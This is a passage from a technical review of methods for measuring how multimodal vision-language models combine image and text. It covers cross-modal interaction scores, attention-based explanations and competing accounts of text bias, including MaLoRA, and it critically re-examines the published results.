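Attention weights do link pairs of tokens, so early methods tried to get more out of them by combining layers. For attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, the formula is

$$R = (I + \bar{A}_L)\cdots(I + \bar{A}_2)(I + \bar{A}_1)$$

Here $\bar{A}_\ell$ contains the attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ is included because each token keeps its own vector when a layer adds something to it. Implementations also rescale the rows. If the answer's token has a weight of 0.5 on the word "collar", and "collar" has a weight of 0.4 on a patch one layer earlier, this path adds $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ to the patch's score.

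Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, point out that rollout does not distinguish contributions for an answer from contributions against it, so effects that should cancel add up instead. Their own method multiplies each weight by its gradient, which is how fast the answer's score rises as that weight increases:

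$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

The plus sign means that negative products become zero. If two heads each give a patch a weight of 0.5, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.4, rollout uses the average weight, 0.5. The gradient method gets 0.2 from the first head and 0 from the second, an average of 0.1. This corrects part of the problem but discards the evidence against the answer.

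For models with cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues keep four tables, one within each modality and two between them. The text-to-image table has a row for each word and a column for each patch, and each entry estimates how much a patch affected the answer by way of a word. An entry can be large even when the effects of the patch and the word simply add up, so it doesn't measure their interaction. To explain a classification, the researchers then read off the row for a summary token, which again leaves two maps, one with a score for each word and one with a score for each patch.

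### Removing the interaction

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, took a different approach, which was to remove the interaction and see how much accuracy the model lost. Their method, EMAP, finds the closest approximation to a model that only adds a score for the text to a score for the image. For a test set of $N$ texts $t$ and images $v$, the approximation is

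$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The first term is the average output for this text over all the images, and the second is the average for this image over all the texts. Both include the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign there, but the algorithm subtracts.)

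For the earlier questions about a red or a blue ball, a perfect model gives "yes" a score of 1 when the question matches the picture and 0 when it doesn't. Every average is 0.5, so the approximation gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every pair and does no better than chance.

Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT, a transformer from 2019, on two sets of questions designed to require both inputs:

| Questions | LXMERT | Without interactions | Always the commonest answer |
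|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Interactions between image and text therefore added 30 points to LXMERT's score on one set and 19 on the other. Without them, LXMERT scored close to the 44.3% and 41.1% that question-only networks had scored on the full tests, so much of its remaining score could come from a language prior. On seven other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures, removing the interactions often lowered the score little or not at all, even where a transformer had outscored a simpler, purely additive model. So a better score from a model that can combine image and text is weak evidence that it combines them.

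EMAP uses real texts and images without blanking any of them, but it pairs questions with pictures they weren't written for. It also needs all $N^2$ pairs, or 250,000 for 500 examples. Because it measures the loss of accuracy, it can miss interactions that don't improve accuracy. One such interaction, a false hint that stops a model from using the picture, is harmful and matters a great deal for modality bias.

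### What a text share conceals

The average behind the map scores above is the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where each member's share of a team's winnings is the average of what that member adds over every order in which the team could assemble. With two inputs, there are only two orders to average over.

In the blank-image experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 34.91% with the text only, 28.73% with the picture only and 48.32% with both. The model wasn't tested with neither input, so we assume chance accuracy, 25%. Text adds 9.91 points when it comes first and 19.59 when it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 14.75 points. The picture adds 3.73 or 13.41, so its value is 8.57. The two values add up to the whole gain of 23.32 points over chance, and text's share is 63%.

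The interaction is 48.32 − 34.91 − 28.73 + 25 = 9.68 points. Each Shapley value is what the input adds alone plus half the interaction:

$$14.75 = 9.91 + 4.84 \qquad\qquad 8.57 = 3.73 + 4.84$$

Splitting the interaction equally is fair, but it makes the interaction invisible. The first row below has the measured accuracies, and the other two are invented:

| Model | Text only | Picture only | Both | Text share | Interaction |
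|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.91% | 28.73% | 48.32% | 63% | 9.68 |
| Only adds the inputs | 39.75% | 33.57% | 48.32% | 63% | 0 |
| Always right with both | 34.91% | 28.73% | 100% | 54% | 61.36 |

A model in which image and text do not interact could have the same text share as Qwen. Even a model that answered every question correctly would have a text share above half, because the options contain hints and the picture is of little use without a question. A text share of 63% therefore does not prove bias. Qwen's share is higher than the perfect model's only because Qwen is less accurate with both inputs. Poor vision, missing subject knowledge or neglect of the picture could explain that lower accuracy.

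*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) uses text's share of the Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each modality. Because the measure doesn't depend on accuracy, it gave a meaningful score even to a version of the model ALBEF that rejected every correct caption in a test. That version, trained to answer questions, had an average text share of 62.4%, compared with 56.0% for a version trained to find objects from descriptions. The comparison suggests that training affects the balance between modalities, but the measure can't separate a change in the effect of text alone from a change in its interaction with the image.

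Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, report the interaction separately. For two modalities, their score, InterSHAP, amounts to

$$\frac{|I|}{|I| + |f(T) - f(\varnothing)| + |f(V) - f(\varnothing)|}$$

where $T$ is the text alone, $V$ the image alone and $\varnothing$ neither. The method uses a model's outputs, but with the accuracies above it would give 9.68/23.32, or 41.5%.

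They tested it on artificial data for which they knew the right result. A small network scored 0.2% when one modality contained all the information, 98.0% when only the combination was informative, and 38.6% when both modalities contained the same information. The last score is well above zero because the formula discards the sign of $I$. A model that can answer from either input alone gets 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or 33%, although it never has to combine them. A middling score may thus mean that the model combines the inputs to some extent or that the inputs largely duplicate each other.

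The network also scored 57.8% on data with random labels, where there was nothing to learn. EMAP found a difference of only 0.6 points on this data, because the interactions did not improve the predictions. InterSHAP is better for studying bias, since an interaction can change an answer without making it correct.

### A score for each word and patch

A single percentage doesn't show which part of the picture interacted with which word. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, calculate the interaction for every pair of patch $i$ and word $j$. The other patches and words now matter too, so they choose a random set $S$ of these to leave visible and compute

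$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

where $v$ is the score of an answer. They repeat this for up to 128 random sets and average the results. A missing patch becomes black and a missing word becomes a mask symbol. For one word, the results form a heat map of the patches that interact with it, in red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

The maps are informative but easy to overinterpret. When asked "Are both dogs white?" about a white dog and a brown one, the model ViLT correctly answered "no". The word "white" had negative interactions with the white dog, which Wang and Wang describe as filtering out misleading evidence. But a negative value only means that the word and the dog together gave "no" a lower score than the sum of their separate effects. We would expect a negative value if the white dog counted as evidence for "yes" once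 the question asked about white, and the brown dog outweighed it.

The interpretation of another example depends on which answer Wang and Wang scored. Asked for the colour of a bottle's top, ViLT answered "orange" instead of "white", and the map showed strong positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. Wang and Wang conclude that these objects misled the model. However, the paper describes $v$ as the score of the predicted answer in one place and of the correct answer in another. If $v$ was the score of the correct answer, the positive interactions favoured "white", which is the opposite of their explanation.

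Their summary statistic is the share of the total interaction strength that is positive. It averaged 0.52 both on general questions and on diagnosing rare diseases from faces, although accuracy was 75% on the first and 63% on the second. Random noise would give about 0.5, so these averages are weak evidence of how the model combines its inputs.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, provide stronger checks. Their method, FIxLIP, explains the match scores that CLIP-type models give a picture and a caption. It approximates the score for any set $M$ of visible patches and words by a sum:

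$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The researchers fit the values $e$ to the model's scores on many partly masked inputs, in which each patch or word stays visible with probability $p$. The fitted values are Banzhaf interactions, which are related to Shapley interactions and let the researchers choose how heavily to mask by setting $p$.

In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch showing the word "dollar". The model matched the caption to the image correctly, but partly for the wrong reason. Separate maps for the image and the text could highlight both the word and the patch without showing that the model had connected them.

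For a systematic test, the researchers combined four pictures into one, added a text naming objects, and tested between one and four objects at a time. They then measured what fraction of the interaction strength had the right sign, positive between a word and its own object and negative elsewhere:

| Method | One object | Four objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, one score per token | 0.68 | 0.28 |
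| Shapley values, one score per token | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP, word–patch pairs only | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Random scores get 0.25. The methods with one score per token were almost certain to fail with four objects, because they can't link a particular word to a particular region. XCLIP did better than FIxLIP here but worse when the researchers deleted parts of the input in order of importance and compared the actual scores. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the worse result to XCLIP leaving out the effects of individual tokens and the interactions within each modality.

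### Separating unique, joint and duplicate evidence

All of these methods analyse a finished model from outside. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, instead build the distinction into the model. FL-I²MoE has several parallel networks, or experts. Some handle unique evidence, which only one modality contains. One handles synergy, evidence that appears only when the modalities are combined, and one handles redundancy, where either modality would do. Each expert makes a prediction $\hat{y}_i$, and another network decides how much weight $w_i$ it gets:

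$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i \hat{y}_i$$

An extra term in training pushes the experts towards their roles. An earlier model, I²MoE, had the same design but compressed each modality into one vector. Kim and colleagues keep a vector for each word and patch, so they can look for the pairs that an expert relies on.

They tested it on three tasks: identifying a film's genre from its poster and plot (MM-IMDb), classifying app screens from a screenshot and a wireframe (ENRICO), and detecting hate speech in tweets with pictures (MMHS150K). They kept the encoders that turn inputs into vectors fixed. ENRICO's two inputs are both images, so its results are evidence about combining inputs but not about combining images with text.

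To find pairs, the researchers first picked each expert's most important features with the gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues. They then calculated the interaction for pairs of these, with four random sets of other features per pair. A negative interaction can come from duplication or from conflict, so they added a separate redundancy score. Let $g_u$ and $g_v$ be what the two features add alone, $g_{uv}$ what they add together and $g_{\max}$ the larger of $g_u$ and $g_v$. Ignoring the averaging over random sets, the score is

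$$R = \frac{\max(0, \min(g_{uv}, g_{\max}))}{1 + |g_{uv} - g_{\max}|}$$

The four models from the start of this section show how it behaves:

| Model | Interaction | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the two effects | 0 | 0.5 |
| Needs both | 2 | 0 |
| Needs either one | −2 | 2 |
| Uses only the word | 0 | 2 |

The last row shows a problem with the formula. It uses only the stronger feature in a pair, so a decisive word paired with a useless patch scores as high as a redundant pair. This is especially harmful when studying modality bias, because it makes text dominance look like agreement between text and image. Using the smaller of $g_u$ and $g_v$ in the numerator would fix it. Limiting the candidates to features that matter to the redundancy expert may reduce the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that both members of a pair matter to the answer.

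In the main test, the researchers took the top 10% of features, formed every possible image-text pair from them, and masked 5% of these pairs, either at random or in order of score. The figures are accuracies, except for MM-IMDb, where they are F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added genres.

| Masked pairs | MM-IMDb | ENRICO | MMHS150K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6789 | 0.5479 | 0.7004 |
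| Synergy expert, random | 0.5703 | 0.5137 | 0.6796 |
| Synergy expert, highest interaction | 0.5600 | 0.4795 | 0.6798 |
| Redundancy expert, random | 0.6136 | 0.5240 | 0.6839 |
| Redundancy expert, highest redundancy | 0.5932 | 0.5171 | 0.6745 |

Kim and colleagues write that masking the selected pairs consistently hurt performance more than masking random pairs. This was true in five of the six comparisons, but for synergy on MMHS150K, masking random pairs hurt very slightly more. Most of the other differences are small. The ENRICO accuracies are consistent with a test set of 292 screens, in which case the two differences there are ten screens and two screens. The results come from one trained model per dataset and have no error bars.

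The design also makes it hard to attribute the differences to interaction. Masking a pair removes what each feature does alone as well as what they do together. All the features come from the top 10%, but some are still more important than others, and the researchers' results show that pairs of more important features have larger interactions. Ranking by interaction may therefore just select the more important features. There could also be a bias in the other direction, with the random condition removing more of the input, because 20 random pairs from 20 words and 20 patches would involve about 13 of each, whereas 20 high-scoring pairs might reuse the same few. Masking the word alone, the patch alone and then both would isolate the joint effect, which is what remains after subtracting the separate effects.

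Even perfect results from FL-I²MoE would apply only to models built like it. It is a small classifier, and its synergy expert can't show whether Qwen or LLaVA combines an image with a question.

### Showing interactions to people

A table of thousands of pairs is hard to read. MultiViz, a tool by Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), lets a user pick a word and highlights the parts of the picture that interact with it, such as the birds when the user picks "birds" in a caption. The tool calculates a second derivative, $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, which measures how a small change in the word alters the effect of a small change in the picture. The derivative is zero if the two effects simply add up. Other views show the features in the model's last layer, each feature's weight in the prediction, and further examples that activate it.

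In the user study, people saw the visualisations and tried to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. With separate maps for each modality, they predicted 55.0% of LXMERT's answers. Adding interactions raised this to 65.0%, and adding views of the model's features as well raised it to 81.7%. Only three people tested each version, on 20 questions each, so the gain from interactions is 6 more correct predictions out of 60.

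Liang and colleagues also used the tool to find a bug. Two features in LXMERT's last layer were active on many errors and seemed to concern colour. When the correct or predicted answer was blue, the model was right only 5.5% of the time. They then read the code and found that a widely used version of the software swapped the red and blue channels of every picture. Someone who saw only the answers might have blamed a language prior when the model called an orange object blue.

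They present this as a success in locating the error at the prediction stage, since the model appeared to perceive and combine its inputs correctly. But the swap happened before the model received the picture. The visualisation correctly linked the error to colour but placed it at the wrong stage, and finding the cause required inspecting the code.

Checks this clear are rare. In the review by Kibria and colleagues, 52 studies contained 81 evaluations of explanations. Of these, 47 were qualitative, usually a judgement that the explanation looked sensible or agreed with expert knowledge. Only 3 measured people's responses, and 26 used objective measures, mostly of faithfulness. None of the objective measures quantified the interaction between modalities. None of the studies tested whether scrambling a model's weights changed the explanation. Liang and colleagues report that MultiViz passed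 this basic test.

Agarwal proposes three criteria for better evaluation:

- **Modality influence.** If removing a modality changes the output by $\Delta f$, the explanation must change by at least $\alpha\,\Delta f - \beta$, for fixed numbers $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \geq 0$.
- **Synergistic faithfulness.** Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should preserve the output, and removing them should change it.
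- **Unified stability.** Small changes to one modality that don't alter its meaning should barely change the explanation of either modality.

Agarwal's written argument is stronger than the formulas. It says that when the model ignores the image, the explanation should show this. But if $\Delta f$ is zero, the first criterion only requires a change of at least $-\beta$, which any explanation satisfies. A bright heat map over an X-ray that the model ignored would pass, so the criterion also needs an upper limit. The faithfulness test would reject that map, because removing the highlighted region would change nothing. This test alters one modality at a time, so despite its name it never calculates an interaction. Agarwal offers illustrations but does not use the criteria to compare existing methods.

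### Blank pictures, cost and mechanism

Most of these scores depend on what replaces a missing input. In the worked example, the accuracy with neither input was assumed to be 25%, but always choosing the most frequent option would give 27.8%. Using that figure raises the interaction from 9.68 to 12.48 points and its share of the gain from 41.5% to 60.8%, although the model is unchanged. A black, grey or average picture can reasonably stand in for a missing one, but the model may respond to any of them. MultiViz avoids the choice by using derivatives, which need no blank input but only describe the effect of very small changes, not of removing an object.

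The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 25% with neither input, 50% with either one alone and 100% with both. The interaction is 25 percentage points, but it is zero on a logarithmic scale because each input doubles the probability. EMAP and *MultiSHAP* use a model's raw scores and InterSHAP uses probabilities, so their results aren't directly comparable.

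Partly masked inputs are also unlike a model's training data, so its response to a photograph with half the patches blacked out may be erratic. Raising FIxLIP's $p$ makes the masking lighter. But in tests, explanations computed with $p = 0.7$ described the model better when little of the input was missing, and those computed with $p = 0.3$ did better when most of it was. So no single explanation suits every level of masking. Light masking also has the drawback that neighbouring patches can supply the same information as a missing one.

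Scoring every word–patch pair is slow. *MultiSHAP* took 70 seconds per example on a laptop, for a small model with 49 patches. With 576 image tokens and 12 text tokens there are 6,912 word–patch pairs, and using 128 random sets for each would take roughly 885,000 runs of the model for one question. FIxLIP gets about two million scores with little computation because CLIP processes image and text separately, so some 1,450 masked pictures and as many masked captions can be combined freely. An MLLM processes both in one sequence and needs a new run for every combination. Researchers can save time by first selecting tokens that are important individually, as FIxLIP and FL-I²MoE do, but a token whose positive and negative interactions cancel out may get a low individual score and be dropped.

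These scores mostly describe how the output depends on the input, not how the model computes it. If a false hint in the question made the picture's effect on the answer disappear, the interaction between hint and picture would be strongly negative, which is better evidence of bias than a high text share. But the score would be the same whether the hint kept the model from extracting the relevant detail or the model extracted it and then overrode it in the last layers. To tell these apart, researchers have to intervene on values inside the model, for instance in individual attention heads.

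## Plotting the key vectors of image and text tokens

An attention weight depends on how well one token's query vector matches another token's key vector, so if image tokens get too little attention, their keys may be the reason. Researchers proposed this as the source of text bias in October 2025 and built a training method, MaLoRA, on the idea in 2026. A language model learns its query and key matrices from text, before developers connect it to a vision encoder. According to the researchers, image tokens then produce keys unlike those of the text it learned from, so its queries match text keys better, attention favours text, and the model underuses the image.

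They attribute modality bias to the model's internal architecture rather than to unbalanced data or instruction tuning. But training also sets the matrices that produce the keys, so these explanations are not fully separate.

### What a t-SNE plot can show

Key vectors have far too many dimensions to draw, so the researchers used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat plot. For each point $i$, t-SNE gives every other point $j$ a share that falls with distance:

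$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_k-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}}$$

The method picks $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that points in crowded and sparse regions have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then places the points on the plane, computes shares in a similar way from their positions there, and moves the points to make the two sets of shares agree as closely as possible.

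In the resulting plots, image and text tokens form separate clusters. However, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the gap between clusters in a t-SNE plot doesn't show how separated the data are. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. Adding 1,000 to each gives 1,001 and 1,009, so all the points are almost equally far apart. But every term in t-SNE's formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the plot stays the same. Bergam and colleagues did this with measurements of 2,638 cells, and the plot looked almost the same even though the clusters in the data were much weaker.

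It is also unclear which vectors some of the plots show. The caption for the two Qwen models calls them hidden representations, but the text describes them as keys. A hidden representation is a token's whole vector, which the model multiplies by a matrix to get the key. That step could remove or enlarge a difference between image and text, so a plot of hidden representations is not evidence about the keys.

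### Measuring the distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the distortions of a plot by comparing the two sets of vectors directly. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) defines it as the largest difference in average value that any function from a restricted family can produce between the two sets. In practice, researchers calculate it from similarities between pairs of vectors:

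$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = K_{TT} + K_{VV} - 2K_{TV}$$

Here $K_{TT}$ is the average similarity between two text keys, $K_{VV}$ between two image keys, and $K_{TV}$ between a text key and an image key. If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) uses a common choice of similarity, $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/(2h^2)}$, where $h$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

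For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions from MMBench, the MaLoRA researchers report a distance of 0.94 between image and text keys, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 between keys of the same kind. The image and text keys are therefore separated, and the clusters are not just an artefact of t-SNE. The researchers describe the difference as several orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 47 to 94.

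The size of an MMD means little on its own, because it depends on $h$. Take a single text key at (1, 1) and a single image key at (1, −1). With $h = 1$ their MMD is 1.32, and with $h = 10$ it is 0.20. Comparisons between layers are more informative if the settings stay the same. The 2026 paper gives these values for the original models on MMBench, along with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ:

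| Model | MMD: early, middle, late layer | JS: early, middle, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.51, 0.43, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.44, 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.89, 0.36, 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.44, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.29, 0.47 |

The separation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as measured by MMD, has almost disappeared by the middle layer. If separation made attention favour text, that preference should also be weaker by then. But for the same model, Wu and colleagues' index of text dominance rose sharply from the early layers to the late ones, and *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* found a preference for text at every depth.

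This comparison does not refute the key-space explanation, because attention sinks inflate Wu and colleagues' index and the JS divergence falls less than the MMD. But the two distance measures also give conflicting results. In Qwen3-VL-8B's late layer, the MMD is close to zero while the JS divergence is as high as at the start. Anyone who argues that separation causes modality bias would first have to specify which kind of separation matters.

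### Why separate keys need not favour text

Suppose a query is (1, 0), every text key is (1, 1) and every image key is (1, −1). The two clusters are completely separate, but the query's product with either key is 1, so every token gets the same weight. What matters is where the queries point. If $\bar{k}_T$ and $\bar{k}_V$ are the average text and image keys, the average scores differ by

$$\bar{s}_T - \bar{s}_V = \frac{q \cdot (\bar{k}_T - \bar{k}_V)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

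Only the part of the gap that lies along the query affects the attention scores. The rest may help the model, since a head with a different query could use it to attend to the image tokens. With the query (0, −1), for example, the image keys above score 1 and the text keys −1 before scaling.

A query can also favour one modality when the measured gap between image and text keys is zero. One measure in MaLoRA rescales every key to length 1 and takes the distance between the average image key and the average text key. If the text keys are (2, 0) and the image keys are (1, 0), this distance is zero, but the query (1, 0) scores text twice as high.

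The explanation therefore depends on the scores between actual queries and keys. The MaLoRA researchers report distances between keys and changes in attention, but not these scores. *Look on Demand* comes closer to the evidence needed, as it found higher scores for text than for images in every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B that it examined. It gives much the same explanation, that queries come from text positions and are trained to match text, while image tokens fit poorly into a space that text has shaped.

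That supports the idea that queries match text keys better than image keys, but not that the mismatch between image and text is the reason. The test used 232 school science questions, each with answer options and a written hint. Removing the hint lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 81.9%, so some of the text was worth attending to for its content. The researchers could have separated relevance from modality by supplying the same hint once as text and once as a picture of the text.

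### Bringing the keys together by fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for the explanation would be an intervention, and MaLoRA is meant to provide one. It extends LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model that leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and trains a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

MaLoRA has two branches for adapting the keys and a gate that controls their use for each token, so image and text tokens can get different corrections. Training adds three terms. One penalises the MMD between image and text keys, one preserves the structure among the keys, and one trains the gate to distinguish the modalities.

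MaLoRA scored higher than LoRA on all 14 benchmarks for all three models in the table above. The average gain was 1.1 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The largest gain on a single benchmark was on DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, where Qwen3-VL-8B went from 36.2% to 41.4%. The researchers conclude that the method helps most where the answer depends on visual evidence. But in both Qwen models, MaLoRA added less than 0.4 points on each of the five tests of reading documents, charts and text in images, even though those tests depend on visual evidence just as much.

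One of the larger gains, on the general benchmark MMStar, is partly due to how the weights for the three terms were selected. The researchers tried 27 combinations of weights on MMStar with Qwen3-VL-8B. The scores ranged from 71.7% to 75.0% and averaged 73.0%. The score in the main results is 75.0%, equal to the best of the 27, compared with 70.3% for LoRA. An average combination would have gained 2.7 points instead of 4.7.

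The image and text keys moved slightly closer together. In the early layer on MMBench, the MMD fell from 0.51 to 0.44 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 0.93 to 0.82 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.44 to 0.41 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Attention from text to image tokens rose in most layers. Both comparisons are with the original models, so we can't tell whether ordinary LoRA would have had the same effects. Larger reductions in distance also didn't correspond to larger gains in accuracy, since Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest reduction and the largest average gain.

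To find out which part of MaLoRA matters, the researchers trained versions with only some of the extra terms and tested them on WeMath, another set of visual mathematics problems. These are the gains over LoRA, in points:

| Extra terms in training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty only | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| Gate training only | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| MMD penalty and gate training | 1.61 | 1.90 |
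| All three | 1.84 | 2.65 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the penalty that brings the clusters together brought almost no improvement on its own. In LLaVA it did nearly as well as the full method, but so did training the gate without the penalty, and combining the two did slightly worse than either alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems achievable without explicitly aligning the keys. The table also lacks a version with the extra branch but none of the extra terms, which would show the effect of the added capacity, as MaLoRA trains about an eighth more parameters than LoRA. The paper refers readers to an appendix for a control with the same number of parameters, but the appendix contains no such experiment.

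Extra capacity for images can help without an alignment penalty. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) gave image tokens their own query, key and value matrices, which started as copies of the text matrices and then changed in training. Average accuracy on two vision-centred benchmarks rose from 39.3% to 44.7% with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and from 45.0% to 47.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The training may have brought image and text keys closer together anyway, but nobody measured this.

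General benchmarks test modality bias only indirectly. The MaLoRA researchers also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures accompanied by irrelevant text, which is closer to the problem they set out to explain. On everyday photographs, accuracy was 71.8% with MaLoRA and 71.0% with LoRA. On documents, it was 91.9% and 91.2%. On phishing pages, it was only 5.2% and 2.5%, so the model still failed almost every time. The effect may be small partly because the distance between the keys changed so little. The experiment shows that MaLoRA is a somewhat better way to fine-tune these models than LoRA, but it doesn't show that distant keys cause text bias.

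### Image tokens that arrive rich in meaning

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) propose a different reason for the neglect of images. A vision encoder has already processed the picture through many layers, so image tokens are rich in meaning when they enter the language model, whereas a word enters as a fixed vector that doesn't depend on its context. The researchers argue that the early layers therefore mainly develop the text, and that the model retrieves the image only near the end. They call this a difference in semantic density, though they examined each vector's nearest neighbours rather than measuring density as a quantity. The nearest neighbours of the word "car" were mostly variants of the word, while those of a patch showing a blueberry were other patches of fruit. The researchers chose the image patches by hand, and they compared words with a whole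 vocabulary but patches only with others in the same picture.

Their main experiment used PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and 1,024 image tokens. They saved the image tokens' vectors from layers 2–4 and wrote them over the same tokens' vectors in layers 15–17. Then they did the same with the text tokens. If image tokens hardly change on the way through the model, the old vectors should work as well as the new ones. The researchers measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

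| Model | Image tokens overwritten | Text tokens overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |

The experiment's design nearly guarantees this enormous contrast. The text tokens include the last position, from which the model produces its answer. Overwriting that position just before the output erases the answer, however much meaning the words had when they entered the model. Image tokens can only affect the answer if a later layer uses them, and hardly any layers remain after the replacement. The low figure could mean that the image tokens had not changed, or that the model no longer used them. When the researchers put the early image vectors into PaliGemma-3B's middle layers instead, the divergence was higher, at 0.89, which suggests that the image tokens matter more there.

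A result from PaliGemma2-10B also fits poorly with late retrieval. Copying text vectors from layers 2–6 into the last layers lowered the correct answer's score by 16.70, but copying them from layers 18–22 lowered it by only 0.21. So about halfway through the model's 42 layers, the text tokens already contained almost everything it needed to answer, including whatever it had taken from the picture. The patching would be easier to interpret with two controls, one that overwrites the question but not the last position and one that overwrites the image tokens with those of a different picture.

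The researchers also found that the vectors of image tokens barely change direction from one layer to the next, which they take as a sign that these tokens need little further processing. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, offer a more mechanical explanation. Each layer adds an update to a token's vector, and the size of the update doesn't depend on the vector's length. In LLaVA-1.5, the vectors entering the language model have an average length of about 40 for image tokens and about 1 for text tokens. An update of length 1 at a right angle would turn a text vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but an image vector of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees.

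Li and colleagues tested this by training models with an extra step that shortened the image vectors to match the text vectors. The image and text vectors then changed direction at more similar rates. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 62.0%. The largest gain, 8 points, was on a test without pictures, so the extra step improved more than the use of images. Length does not fully explain the rates of change, because Ovis 2.5 has image vectors about 46 times as long as its text vectors, yet both change direction at similar rates. Even so, a slow change in direction is weak evidence on its own that a vector has rich meaning.

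An experiment by Kim and colleagues also gives direct evidence that image tokens still need processing inside the language model. They trained versions in which image tokens could not collect information from other tokens inside the language model, though text could still attend to them. Average accuracy on the vision-centred benchmarks fell from 39.3% to 24.9% with the 3-billion-parameter language model and from 45.0% to 40.8% with the 7-billion-parameter one. If image tokens arrived fully processed, this restriction should have reduced accuracy only slightly.

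### Replacing image tokens and removing heads

Shanbhag and colleagues tested the link between density and attention by replacing image tokens with text. For each of 100 pictures, they took eight meaningful words from the caption, found the image token most similar to each word, and replaced that token with the word's vector before the first layer. Attention to those positions rose in the early, middle and late layers. The researchers argue that the meaning stayed the same, so the model must have been responding to text that still needed processing.

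However, a text vector also produces a text key, so the key-space explanation predicts the same rise. The replacement probably also changed the meaning. In a LLaVA-type model that Kim and colleagues trained, the words closest to an image token at the input usually had nothing to do with the patch, and the similarity was only about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Also, if the model attends to raw text because the text needs early processing, attention should rise most in the early layers, but in PaliGemma-3B it was highest in the late ones.

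In another experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues suppressed the attention heads that gave the most attention to the image. Another model judged the results:

| Heads suppressed | Captions judged accurate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

The researchers present this as causal evidence that removing the heads makes the model less accurate. That holds for captions, at least with 20 heads removed, although they report no comparison with removing 20 random heads. It doesn't hold for questions, where accuracy rose by 4 points with 5 or 10 heads removed and returned to its starting level with 20. Each analysis used 100 to 200 samples, so the rise amounts to between four and eight questions and could easily be chance. The results don't show that the heads harmed the answers or were needed for them.

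### An experiment to separate the two explanations

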